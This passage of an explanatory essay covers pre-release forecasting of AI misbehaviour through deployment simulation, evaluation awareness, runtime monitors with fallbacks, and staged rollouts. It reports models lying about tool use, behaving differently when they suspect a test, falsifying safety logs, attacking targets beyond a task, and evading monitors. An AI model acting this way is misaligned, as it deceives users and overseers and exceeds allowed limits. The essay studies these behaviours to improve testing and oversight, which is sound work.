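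The sample follows the usage distribution, so the forecast needs no weights. Freezing the graders stops the team from changing a definition after seeing the outcome, but it doesn't make the graders right. If a grader can't detect a certain kind of lie, lies of that kind will be missing from both the forecast and the later count, and the forecast will still look accurate.

The team used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It scored forecasts for the last three. The graders tracked 11 kinds of harmful content, such as harassment or help with violence, and 9 kinds of misconduct, such as deceiving the user. The sample included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out business customers and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts give little information about either.

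### How accurate the forecasts were

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 30 per 100,000, that means a forecast of 20 or 45. Some forecasts were much worse, as these examples for GPT-5.4 show (all rates are per 100,000 answers):

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
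| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was for a steep fall in the rate, but the rate tripled, which made the forecast 21 times too low.

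The team compared its forecasts with those of two simpler methods. One used OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are real conversations that earlier models had handled badly. These prompts cover only harmful content. In 13 cases, the rate of one kind of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes this large.

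The gap between 92% and 54% comes partly from one category, extremism, which accounts for three of the challenging prompts' six misses. No model gave an unsafe answer to any of the extremism prompts, so the comparison could only be a tie. Without extremism, the scores are 9 of 10 and, for the challenging prompts, 7 of 10.

The other method assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Deployment simulation had no overall advantage over this. For GPT-5.4, it was closer on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and its average score was no better. It was closer on 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which OpenAI considers the most important to predict correctly. But nobody knows before release which rates will change, and picking them afterwards favours the simulation, because an assumption of no change is bound to be wrong about them.

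Developers need to know how far to trust a forecast of a large change. For eight kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's actual rates by a factor of at least 1.5, and only five of those forecasts got the direction of the change right. Simulating both models and comparing the results, as the team did when it predicted directions, works better because errors common to both simulations cancel out. For example, the simulations put harassment at about half its real rate for both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but correctly predicted that the rate would fall.

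The GPT-5.4 forecasts also weren't all made before the model's release. Williams and colleagues registered the first set on 6 March 2026. They made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The original forecasts were more accurate than estimates from the challenging prompts for 7 of 9 kinds of harmful content, but chance alone would produce an advantage that large about one time in seven. The final analysis has a lower p-value, 0.047, but the team doesn't treat it as confirmation because they corrected errors in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

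The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has been tested on only one real case, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. An audit of the simulated answers would have found it before release. It was fairly common, and it was the only significant new misbehaviour that the team knew of in those ChatGPT conversations. For GPT-5.4, an audit of real conversations found nothing new. The team concludes that any new kind probably occurs in fewer than 3 of 100,000 answers. This assumes that the auditor catches anything that appears at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations.

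### An unfaithful environment or changed inputs

A forecast can fail because the simulation runs the model under different conditions from the real product, or because users of the new model say different things from users of the old one. After release, the team could separate these errors by also replaying users' conversations with GPT-5.4 through the same model.

Suppose graders flag 40 of every 100,000 answers GPT-5.4 gives in real use. In replays, they flag 10 per 100,000 when GPT-5.4 answers again in its own conversations, and 8 when it answers in GPT-5.2's. The real figure and the first replay use the same model and conversations, so the fourfold error must come from the environment. The two replays differ only in their conversations, which account for a further factor of 1.25. Together, the two errors make the forecast of 8 five times too low. The errors can also cancel, so if the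 replay of GPT-5.2's conversations had given 40, the forecast would have been right by luck.

For GPT-5.4, the simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had matched the real one perfectly, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main fault was generating the answers with different software from ChatGPT's, and has since corrected this. This is encouraging because engineers can repair a simulation but can't control what users ask. How much the repair will improve the next set of forecasts is not yet known.

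Changes in the inputs still affect how often a model misbehaves. The rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. OpenAI also updated its instructions to the models during those weeks, so users may not have caused all of this variation. Even so, conversations from the last few weeks probably give a better forecast than a sample from several months.

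### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

Replaying real conversations also makes a test harder for the model to recognise. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, or its stated belief that it is. It matters because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will do well in testing and then misbehave in real use.

Williams and colleagues used three methods to measure how aware GPT-5.2 was of being tested. They showed complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked it to classify each as real use or a test. They used one monitor to search the model's chain of thought for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and another to look for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee the model.

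| Source | Classed as a test when asked | States that it is an alignment test | Metagaming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated answers | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

Scheming means secretly working against the people in charge, and reward hacking means cheating to get a high score. The detector recognized 98.9% to 100% of the tests in each traditional group, mostly because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests often came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

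Replayed conversations passed this check easily, but the conditions were favourable because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had begun itself. In an actual forecast, a different model wrote the earlier answers, and the new model might detect that their style differs from its own.

### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

A test can still be valid if the model recognises it. GPT-5.2 may solve an AIME problem exactly as it would for a user, even if it can identify the problem's source. The detector's figure of nearly 100% shows only that the model can recognise the test when asked. To find out whether recognition affects the result, researchers have to change whether the model takes the task to be a test, while keeping the task the same.

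*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) varies the instructions given to a model built to produce a marker more often when a situation looks like a test. Adding a line saying that this was an evaluation made the marker more common, while a line saying that it was not an evaluation cut the rate to nearly zero. Telling the model that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a developer can also evaluate a model in deployment. The experiment shows that a simple change of wording can reveal whether a model behaves differently when it appears to be tested, but it does not show how often ordinary models do so.

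Some evidence comes from an ordinary model. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), written with the research group Apollo, reports that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes remarked that a task looked like a test of alignment, and that this belief changed how often it misbehaved. During training meant only to improve the model's abilities, such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% of answers on alignment tests.

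A lack of such remarks is harder to interpret. On a test that tempts the model to falsify safety logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misconduct from 95.2% to 0.7% between a late stage of that training and o3's release. The researchers couldn't yet tell whether the model had become more honest or had stopped writing down its thoughts about being graded.

A model's internal activity also provides evidence of whether it distinguishes tests from deployment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the internal activity of six models, and it separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUC above 0.7. Pushing the models' activity in the direction the probe had found changed how often several of them wrote that they were in a test. So what a model writes about being tested is connected to what it represents internally, but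 neither measurement can replace the other, and neither shows by itself that the model acts on the information.

Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which the model had to solve hard security puzzles in a simulated environment. In 60 of 499 runs, it attacked targets on the simulated internet that were not part of the task. When the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly, it did so in 2 of 500. The model often considered that the environment might be fake, and was sometimes right. If it attacked only when it correctly believed that nothing was real, the result would be weak evidence about how it would behave on real networks. But models from other companies have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond their task, so the belief doesn't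 guarantee safety.

Apollo also tested GPT-6 Astra, which mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Because of this and the short time available, Apollo doesn't treat the low rates of misbehaviour it saw as substantial evidence either way.

### Simulating the tools that an agent uses

A developer mostly needs the text to replay a chat. An agent also reads files, runs programs and contacts other computers, and the results depend on the state of those systems at that moment. Recreating that state exactly is often impractical, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

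Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model play the part of the tools. They gave it four aids:

- **The record of the original run**, so that the same command gets the same result, including any network failure.
- **A copy of the program code from that time**, in which it can run commands that don't need the outside world.
- **A database of past commands and responses**, which shows what real results look like.
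- **Read-only access to network services.**

They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to its coding agent, Codex. GPT-5.4 saw two endings of the same task, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. When the simulation ran without the aids, GPT-5.4 chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, it did so 49.5% of the time, about as often as guessing would.

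This shows that one judge couldn't tell the endings apart, though a better judge might. The forecast is meant to predict rates of misbehaviour, so a more direct check is to replay GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 and compare the rates in the replay with the real ones. The two sets of rates were close.

OpenAI used the same method for the simulated coding tasks in GPT-6 Astra's system card. Astra received 34 serious flags and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, a difference too large to attribute to chance. However, the simulation was less convincing this time. A judge preferred the simulated ending in 42.6% of comparisons. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models.

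When OpenAI left out every task on which either model voiced such a suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Stated suspicion therefore doesn't explain the difference, though unstated suspicion still could. The monitor also relied on the chain of thought to identify misbehaviour, and Astra's is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol's to contain anything incriminating. Some of the improvement may therefore be due to Astra's misbehaviour being harder to detect.

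### Replaying public conversations

Outside testers usually can't access a company's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) instead replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. Researchers collected these chats in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to share their conversations.

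Estimates based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44 for the three models in the main study, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on recent private data. WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Replaying its conversations elicited calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the real rate, although the old conversations contained no such behaviour. WildChat is therefore useful to an auditor with no private data, but hardly accurate enough for choosing between two similar models.

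Errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents as for the other kinds. WildChat is of little use for studying these six kinds, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

Outsiders also can't usually read a model's full chain of thought. When the main study hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned conduct rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance. Hiding it would matter more for misbehaviour that depends on intent, such as hiding uncertainty from the user.

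Public conversations make it possible to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to judge the answers. Eleven of the models also appear in a ranking from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations, and the two rankings of those models were almost identical. Sheahan and Carroll warn that GPT-5.4 may favour OpenAI's models. They got nearly the same order when they repeated the judging with o3, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. They also suspect that both rankings may mostly reflect common faults, such as giving in too easily to users, rather than the rare and dangerous behaviour that Petri is designed to find.

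### Rare disasters, new abilities and people who react

Like any random sample, a replay will usually miss very rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages, so testers still need to search for rare failures deliberately. A replay also leaves out requests that users never made because the old model couldn't carry them out. If the new model can manage a user's bank account and the old one couldn't, replaying last month's conversations will rarely show whether the new model would lose the user's money.

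The user's next message is missing too, because the replay stops after one answer. A grader can flag flattery in the new model's answer, but the replay can't show whether that flattery would have brought the user back every night. In early experiments, simulating several further messages didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. Simulated users can also behave differently from real ones. In the medical study by Bean, Payne and colleagues, simulated patients did far better than real people. A shadow run, which uses live inputs, would keep the conversations up to date but still wouldn't show how people react to the new answers.

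Driving simulators face the same difficulty. Suppose engineers replay a recorded drive with new software driving the car, and it brakes earlier than the old software did. The car behind repeats its recorded motion and hits the test car, although a real driver would probably have slowed down. The engineers can program the other cars to react, but then they have to show that those cars react as real drivers do.

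Engineers can check a driving simulator by recreating past real drives in it, with the same software the car used. If the real car needed 45 metres to stop on a wet track and the simulated one needs 38, some crashes will not show up in simulation. Engineers can check the simulated sensors by giving the software a real camera image and its simulated copy, then comparing which pedestrians it detects in each. They may have adjusted the simulator until it matched the old drives, so a harder test is to use it to predict the results of new drives and then carry them out. Agreement on dry roads in daylight is weak evidence about snow at night, so the real drives have to cover the conditions for which engineers want to rely on the simulator.

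## Building in feedback so that less must be tested in advance

No replay or simulator covers everything, so some errors will still occur in real use. Engineers can limit the harm by building a system that measures its own results and corrects errors while it runs. If the correction works, some properties of the system matter much less and don't need close testing.

### An amplifier that corrects itself

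An amplifier multiplies an input signal by a factor called its gain, A. The gain is hard to keep constant, because it changes with temperature and differs from one component to the next. An amplifier with feedback therefore subtracts a small fraction b of its output from its input, and multiplies only the difference:

output = A × (input − b × output)

Solving for the output gives the overall gain:

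output ÷ input = A ÷ (1 + Ab)

If A is 10,000 and b is 0.01, the overall gain is 10,000 ÷ 101, or 99.0. If A then halves to 5,000, the overall gain is 5,000 ÷ 51, or 98.0, a fall of only about 1%. The weaker amplifier produces less output, so the circuit subtracts less from the input, which makes up for nearly all of the loss. The manufacturer therefore doesn't need to know A accurately, but the gain is much lower than it would be without feedback, 99 instead of 10,000.

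Feedback gives no such protection against errors in b. A 10% rise in b, from 0.01 to 0.011, lowers the overall gain by about 9%, to 90.1. Testing therefore has to shift from the amplifier to the part that measures the output.

Feedback can also make a system unstable if the measurement arrives late. Suppose a car is 1 metre left of the centre of its lane, and ten times a second it moves sideways to cancel the whole error in its latest measurement. If the measurement is current, the car is centred after one step. If each measurement is one step old, the car keeps correcting an error it has already removed, and swings between 1 metre left and 1 metre right forever. If each measurement is two steps old, the swings grow. So anyone who relies on feedback has to test its timing as well as its accuracy.

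### A learned controller with a monitor and a fallback

The Simplex architecture applies this idea to controllers that nobody can fully verify. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller as the fallback, and a monitor that selects between them. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) uses the broader term "run-time assurance", which also covers filters that slightly adjust an unsafe command instead of switching to a fallback.

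The monitor must act before something goes wrong. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't brake in time. A state is safe only if the fallback can prevent a violation from then on, and all such states together form the safe region. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) uses a ground rover as an example. If the fallback brakes at a rate a, a rover travelling at speed v needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so it is in the safe region if every obstacle is further away than that.

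Because the monitor checks only at intervals, it also has to allow for what could happen before the next check. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS*, show how to prove such a rule for a car on a straight road. The car may accelerate only if

distance to the obstacle > distance covered before the next check + braking distance from the speed reached by then

Suppose a car is travelling towards an obstacle at 20 metres per second, can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared and brake at 6, and has a monitor that checks every tenth of a second. Before the next check, the car could cover 2.0 metres and reach 20.3 metres per second, and it would then need 34.3 metres to stop. The fallback has to take over once the obstacle is 36.4 metres away. If the monitor checked every half second, this distance would be 48.9 metres.

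The braking rate now has the role of b. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, a car that follows the 36.4-metre rule could hit the obstacle at almost 12 metres per second, however good the learned controller is. If the designers assumed wet roads from the start, the fallback would take over at 53.5 metres, even on dry roads where there is no danger yet. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) show the same trade-off more generally in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. The more cautiously engineers certify the fallback's safe region, the less freedom the learned controller has. They therefore prepare several fallbacks and choose between them according to the situation.

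Fulton and Platzer's proof covers every disturbance up to a stated size, including unlikely ones, since even those may occur on a long drive. The proof applies only while the car moves as the equations predict, so Fulton and Platzer also generate a second monitor to check that it does.

The designers also have to decide when to return control to the learned controller. Wong, Schierman and colleagues, in *Towards Run-time Assurance of Advanced Propulsion Algorithms*, tried run-time assurance on a simulated jet engine at NASA and found that readings often crossed a limit briefly and then returned to normal. Leaving the fallback in control for the rest of the flight would be safe but perhaps too cautious, while switching back immediately can make control alternate between the two. One of Phan and colleagues' solutions is to simulate the learned controller first and return control to it only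 if it wouldn't trigger another switch within a set time.

They also retrain the controller while the fallback is in control. In one of their experiments with a balancing pendulum, the fallback replaced each unsafe command during training, and the controller learned from the replacement. The trained controllers still gave an unsafe command in every one of 1,000 test runs. When training penalised unsafe commands instead, the controllers gave none. A controller trained behind a monitor may therefore never learn to give safe commands on its own.

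### Automatic recovery in fighter aircraft

The same design can protect a human pilot. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, 75% of F-16 pilot deaths happen when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, for example after losing consciousness in a tight turn. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is meant to prevent this. Its single fallback manoeuvre is to roll the aircraft until the wings are level, then pull up at five times the force of gravity.

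The monitor keeps predicting the path the aircraft would follow if the manoeuvre began now, and compares it with a digital terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system takes over. It gives control back as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain. Nobody has to work out the whole safe region in advance, because the computer checks each state as it arises.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. As Hobbs and colleagues recount, the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor was still shouting over the radio when the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

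The system has to act late enough not to annoy pilots. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that a takeover is not a nuisance if it comes less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the manoeuvre would still work, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up by then.

Auto GCAS's designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with pilots. The system stays inactive during landing and refuelling, and pilots can interrupt it or turn it off. It also disables itself if it detects a fault in a system it relies on, since a faulty navigation unit could otherwise make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. Ranking collisions third makes sense because the system can't prevent them if pilots turn it off, and one pilot told researchers that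 a single false takeover would probably be enough to make pilots do that.

By Lockheed Martin's count, Auto GCAS has saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported the same figures in December, as a minimum, from the head of the company's Israeli branch. This is good evidence that the system can save lives, but weak evidence of how often it would fail to. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that it can prevent 98% of deaths from ground collisions. Even if the system had never missed, 12 successes would rule out only a miss rate above 22%, at 95% confidence. Supporting the 98% figure would take 149 successes in a row, so that figure must rest on other evidence. The count of saves also leaves out the times the system took control when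 it didn't need to.

### What still needs full verification

In NASA's engine study, Wong and colleagues exempt only the advanced controller from full verification. Engineers still have to verify the monitor, the fallback controller and the software that switches between controllers to the standard required of the whole system. The sensors need the same care, because a proved rule about distances is no use if the system measures distance wrongly.

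These parts are usually much simpler than the learned controller, and engineers can verify them without relying on how it works. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers therefore don't have to repeat this verification when the controller changes. This is a large advantage for AI, since developers may retrain a model every few weeks. They still want some confidence in the controller itself, and Zheng and colleagues add that testing the complete system is still needed to find the ways it can fail and to set the monitor's thresholds.

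A simple fallback can be hard to design for some systems, such as a dozen aircraft that have to avoid each other. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need to verify it in advance. At each step:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback, which may be another neural network, adds commands that should bring the system to safety afterwards.
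3. A decision module simulates the whole plan and checks that it stays safe indefinitely.
4. If the plan passes, the module stores it and carries out the first command. If the plan fails, or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command of the last plan that passed.

A car's plan might be to accelerate for a tenth of a second, then pull over and stop. If the next plan fails the check, the car finishes the stored plan by pulling over and stopping.

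Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers do, provided it starts with a safe plan and the decision module never accepts an unsafe one. In a simulation, neural networks alone steered two F-16s into each other. With the decision module, 15 aircraft crossed the same circle without coming within 1,500 feet of one another.

The parts that must be proved correct have changed again, and are now the decision module and its model of how the aircraft fly. If the model is wrong about how fast the aircraft can turn, the module may accept plans that end in a collision. The proof also doesn't show that the system is useful, because it would also hold for a module that rejected every new plan.

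### How much testing a monitor can save

Suppose a company wants to show that its driverless car does something dangerous at most once in a million hours. By the rule of three, the company would have to test the complete car for about 3 million hours without a failure, which would take one car more than 340 years.

Now suppose the car has a monitor and a reliable fallback. If the AI gives an unsafe command at most once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses at most 1 in 1,000 of these, the combined rate is

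1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in a million hours

The company can test the two claims separately. The first requires about 3,000 hours of driving without an unsafe command. The second requires about 3,000 challenges. In each, testers feed the monitor an unsafe command, in a simulator or on a closed track, and see whether it reacts in time. If each challenge takes a minute, the total is 50 hours.

This estimate slightly understates the testing needed. With the Bonferroni correction for two claims, the company needs about 3,700 hours and 3,700 challenges. It also needs to test the fallback, because if that fails in 1 of 1,000 takeovers, the combined failure rate doubles. Even with another few thousand tests for the fallback, the total is a tiny fraction of 3 million hours.

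But the calculation assumes that the monitor is as good at catching the AI's own unsafe commands as it is at catching the testers'. Suppose 1% of the AI's unsafe commands have a cause that also blinds the monitor, such as low sun shining into a camera that both use. The monitor misses all of those and 1 in 1,000 of the rest:

1/1,000 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) = 11 in a million hours

The rate is eleven times worse, and a better monitor would hardly help:

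| Design | Dangerous events per million hours |
| --- | --- |
| No shared causes | 1.0 |
| 1% shared causes | 11.0 |
| 1% shared causes, monitor ten times better | 10.1 |
| 1% shared causes, AI ten times better | 1.1 |
| 0.1% shared causes | 2.0 |

An F-16 accident in South Korea in May 2023 shows how one fault can both cause an error and disable the safeguard against it. The U.S. Air Force accident report says that the aircraft partially lost electrical power in cloud 11 seconds after take-off, which gave the pilot a false horizon without any warning of a failure. The pilot became disoriented, flew too low to recover and ejected safely. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the navigation system and Auto GCAS, which is meant to rescue disoriented pilots, were among the systems that failed within 30 seconds.

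Testers could look for shared causes by watching how the monitor handles unsafe commands that the AI gives on its own. To rule out shared causes making the monitor miss 1% of these commands, they would need to see 299 of them without a miss. At one command per 1,000 hours, that takes about 299,000 hours of driving. Confirming the full claim of 1 miss in 1,000 takes about 3 million hours, which eliminates the saving. Butler and Finelli's objection to pairs of separately written programs therefore applies to monitors too.

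The monitor reduces the testing needed only if engineers have other reasons to believe that shared causes of failure are rare. They can list everything that the AI and the monitor both depend on, such as power, cameras, maps and clocks, then make each one fail on purpose and include the results among the challenges. They can also remove shared dependencies. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends doing this by using different algorithms or kinds of sensor. Low sun won't blind a monitor that uses radar, though heavy snow might still affect both radar and camera. The list can miss a dependency, so the result is a reasoned estimate rather than a statistical limit like the one from 3 million hours.

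### Where a monitor and fallback do not work

Some systems have no safe state to fall back to. A delivery robot can usually stop, and an aircraft can circle until its fuel runs low, but a surgical robot that stops halfway through closing an artery leaves the patient bleeding. Fallbacks can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case where an aircraft is about to both hit the ground and enter forbidden airspace. The manoeuvre that avoids the ground may take it into that airspace. If no fallback is good enough, the learned controller has to meet the safety target by itself, so the company has to test it directly.

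Feedback also comes too late for some kinds of harm. It works only if the system can detect the problem, switch to a fallback and recover before the harm is done. The X-ray team's quality check is fast enough for blurred images, because the software can measure blur immediately and leave the image in the ordinary queue. The team can then test the quality check instead of testing the tool on every kind of blur. But if the tool misses a collapsed lung on a clear image, the team can't detect the mistake until a radiologist reads the image or the patient gets worse, so it still has to measure the miss rate on clear images in advance.

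False alarms can cancel the benefit. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36 million checks in 1,000 hours. If one check in a million raises a false alarm, the monitor causes 36 needless takeovers for every unsafe command by the AI. In a lift, these might only make the doors reopen too often, but in a car on a motorway, each could mean an emergency stop. If 1 in 1,000 of those stops led to a rear-end crash, the monitor would cause 36 crashes per million hours, far more than the one dangerous event the company wanted to allow. If the false alarms led people to turn the monitor off 5% of the time, the rate of dangerous events from the AI would rise from 1 to about 51 per million hours.

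The method also needs a definition of "unsafe" that a computer can check. Even for cars, the usual definition is narrow. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier work focuses on concerns such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road, so a monitor could accept a command that is safe at the moment but leaves the car unable to finish its journey within its remaining budget.

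Advice is much harder to monitor. The hospitals can fall back on staff to write their letters, but no rule covers every way a letter might mislead a patient. The hospitals could use a grader as the monitor, but the one in the earlier example caught only 90% of bad letters. It would reduce the number that reach patients tenfold instead of a thousandfold, and it might share the letter-writing model's misconceptions if both were trained on similar text. A model may also be able to evade its monitor deliberately, as GPT-6 Astra sometimes could when testers told it to. If it does, a miss rate measured on planted mistakes no longer applies.

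A chatbot that gives medical advice may not have a safe fallback either. Even refusing to answer can be dangerous, because someone with a sudden severe headache may then decide to wait until morning to get help.

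## Releasing in stages, monitoring and retesting after updates

A monitor inside a system has to catch an error before it does harm, often within a fraction of a second. People watching from outside have longer and can notice kinds of error that nobody designed a monitor for, but they usually notice an error only after it has affected someone. Developers can limit the damage by opening a system to a few people first and widening access as evidence comes in.

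### From shadow run to standing monitoring

The ten hospitals could introduce their X-ray tool in four stages:

| Stage | What the team learns | Who bears the risk | What triggers a halt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Shadow run:** the tool reads every new image, but staff don't see its flags | Misses, false flags and speed on live images | Almost nobody, since care stays the same | Too many misses, or flags that arrive too late to help |
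| **Small release:** one hospital sees the flags | How radiologists and ward staff react | That hospital's patients | 3 misses in 30 days, or staff who ignore the flags |
| **Wider release:** three hospitals, then all ten | Differences between hospitals, and rarer failures | Patients at each hospital that joins | 3 misses in 30 days at one hospital, or 8 at all ten together |
| **Standing monitoring:** the checks continue for as long as the tool is in use | Changes over time, such as the effect of a scanner update | All patients | The same alarms, or a sudden change in the number of flags |

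A halt means that the software stops reordering images and the radiologists go back to the ordinary queue.

A shadow run tests the tool on current images and the hospitals' own network, which a test on archived images can't do. The team should decide beforehand what happens if the tool flags an image that a radiologist has reported as clear. Ignoring the flag to protect the experiment could harm the patient, so a second radiologist should look at the image. Like a replay, though, a shadow run can't show what happens when people act on the tool's output.

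The choice of hospital for the small release matters because the first to volunteer probably has keen staff and good scanners. The hospital with the oldest scanner should join early in the wider release, while few others depend on the tool. If the team randomizes the order of the remaining hospitals, it can fairly compare those still waiting with those already using the tool over the same months.

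Carmakers do something similar, installing different software versions on subsets of their vehicles and measuring the results, as Bosch and Olsson (2026) describe in *Learning Loops in the Age of AI*. Small fleets limit what such experiments can show. Bosch and Olsson also report, from years of work with companies, that most have plenty of data from products in use but don't necessarily act on it. The hospitals should therefore name one person who receives the alarms and has the authority to halt the tool.

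### An alarm for the X-ray tool

The ten hospitals see about 300 collapsed lungs in 30 days. A tool at the 1% limit would miss 3 of them on average, and one with a miss rate of 5% would miss 15. The team has to choose a number of misses that sounds the alarm:

| Alarm sounds at | Chance if the miss rate is 1% | If it is 2% | If it is 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 misses | 18% | 72% | 99.9% |
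| 8 misses | 1% | 25% | 98% |
| 12 misses | under 0.01% | 2% | 82% |

An alarm at 8 misses is a reasonable choice. A tool exactly at the limit would set it off by chance about once in seven years, while a tool that missed 5% would almost certainly set it off in the first full period. The alarm would be much slower to detect a smaller change, taking about four months on average if the miss rate doubled to 2%.

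These figures assume separate 30-day periods. A fault that starts on day 20 has its misses split between two periods, and neither may reach 8. Checking a rolling total every morning avoids this but gives a good tool many more chances to cross the line by accident. A common alternative is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. To distinguish a 5% miss rate from 1%, the team keeps a running score:

- each miss adds ln(0.05 ÷ 0.01), or 1.61
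- each collapsed lung that the tool finds subtracts 0.04, because ln(0.95 ÷ 0.99) is −0.04
- the score never falls below zero

The alarm sounds when the score passes a threshold, which the team can set by simulating how often a good tool would reach it. The score rises with each miss and falls as the tool finds other cases, so it builds up when misses come close together, which can happen at any time.

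As in the tests before release, one total for all ten hospitals can hide a fault at one of them. If a scanner update raised the miss rate at one hospital to 20% while the others stayed at 1%, the combined alarm would sound only about two thirds of the time. A separate alarm for that hospital, set at 3 misses among its 30 collapsed lungs, would sound 96% of the time. But the separate alarm would detect a miss rate of 5% only 19% of the time, so the hospitals need both alarms.

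Some warning signs are visible without a diagnosis. If the tool flags all 10 collapsed lungs and one in ten of the other 490 images, it raises about 59 flags a day. That number rarely varies by more than about 15 by chance. A fall to 35 on the day after a scanner update is a good reason to look at some images that afternoon, though it doesn't prove that the tool is missing patients.

### What a small release can and can't limit

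Now suppose the team doesn't learn of each miss immediately, because doctors need 14 days to confirm the diagnoses, for example with later scans. If the tool misses 5%, the eighth miss across the ten hospitals happens after about 16 days, but the team doesn't learn of it until about day 30. In those two weeks the hospitals see another 140 collapsed lungs, and the tool misses 7 of them on average. A single hospital would see only 14 in that time, and the tool would miss 0.7 on average.

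Starting with one hospital therefore limits the harm done during the delay, but the team still needs the same number of failures to notice the problem. If the team waits for 8 misses, the tool misses about 15 patients in total with ten hospitals and about 9 with one. The single hospital would take about 160 days to reach its eighth miss, and the alarm would sound two weeks later.

A short, small release can therefore reveal large faults, but it gives little evidence about small ones. One hospital sees about 7 collapsed lungs in a week, and a tool with a 5% miss rate has a 70% chance of finding them all. A team that widens access after a good first week has learned that the software runs and that staff can use it, but has hardly tested the miss rate. Each stage should last at least as long as its alarm period plus the time diagnoses take to arrive.

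### Failures that nobody reports

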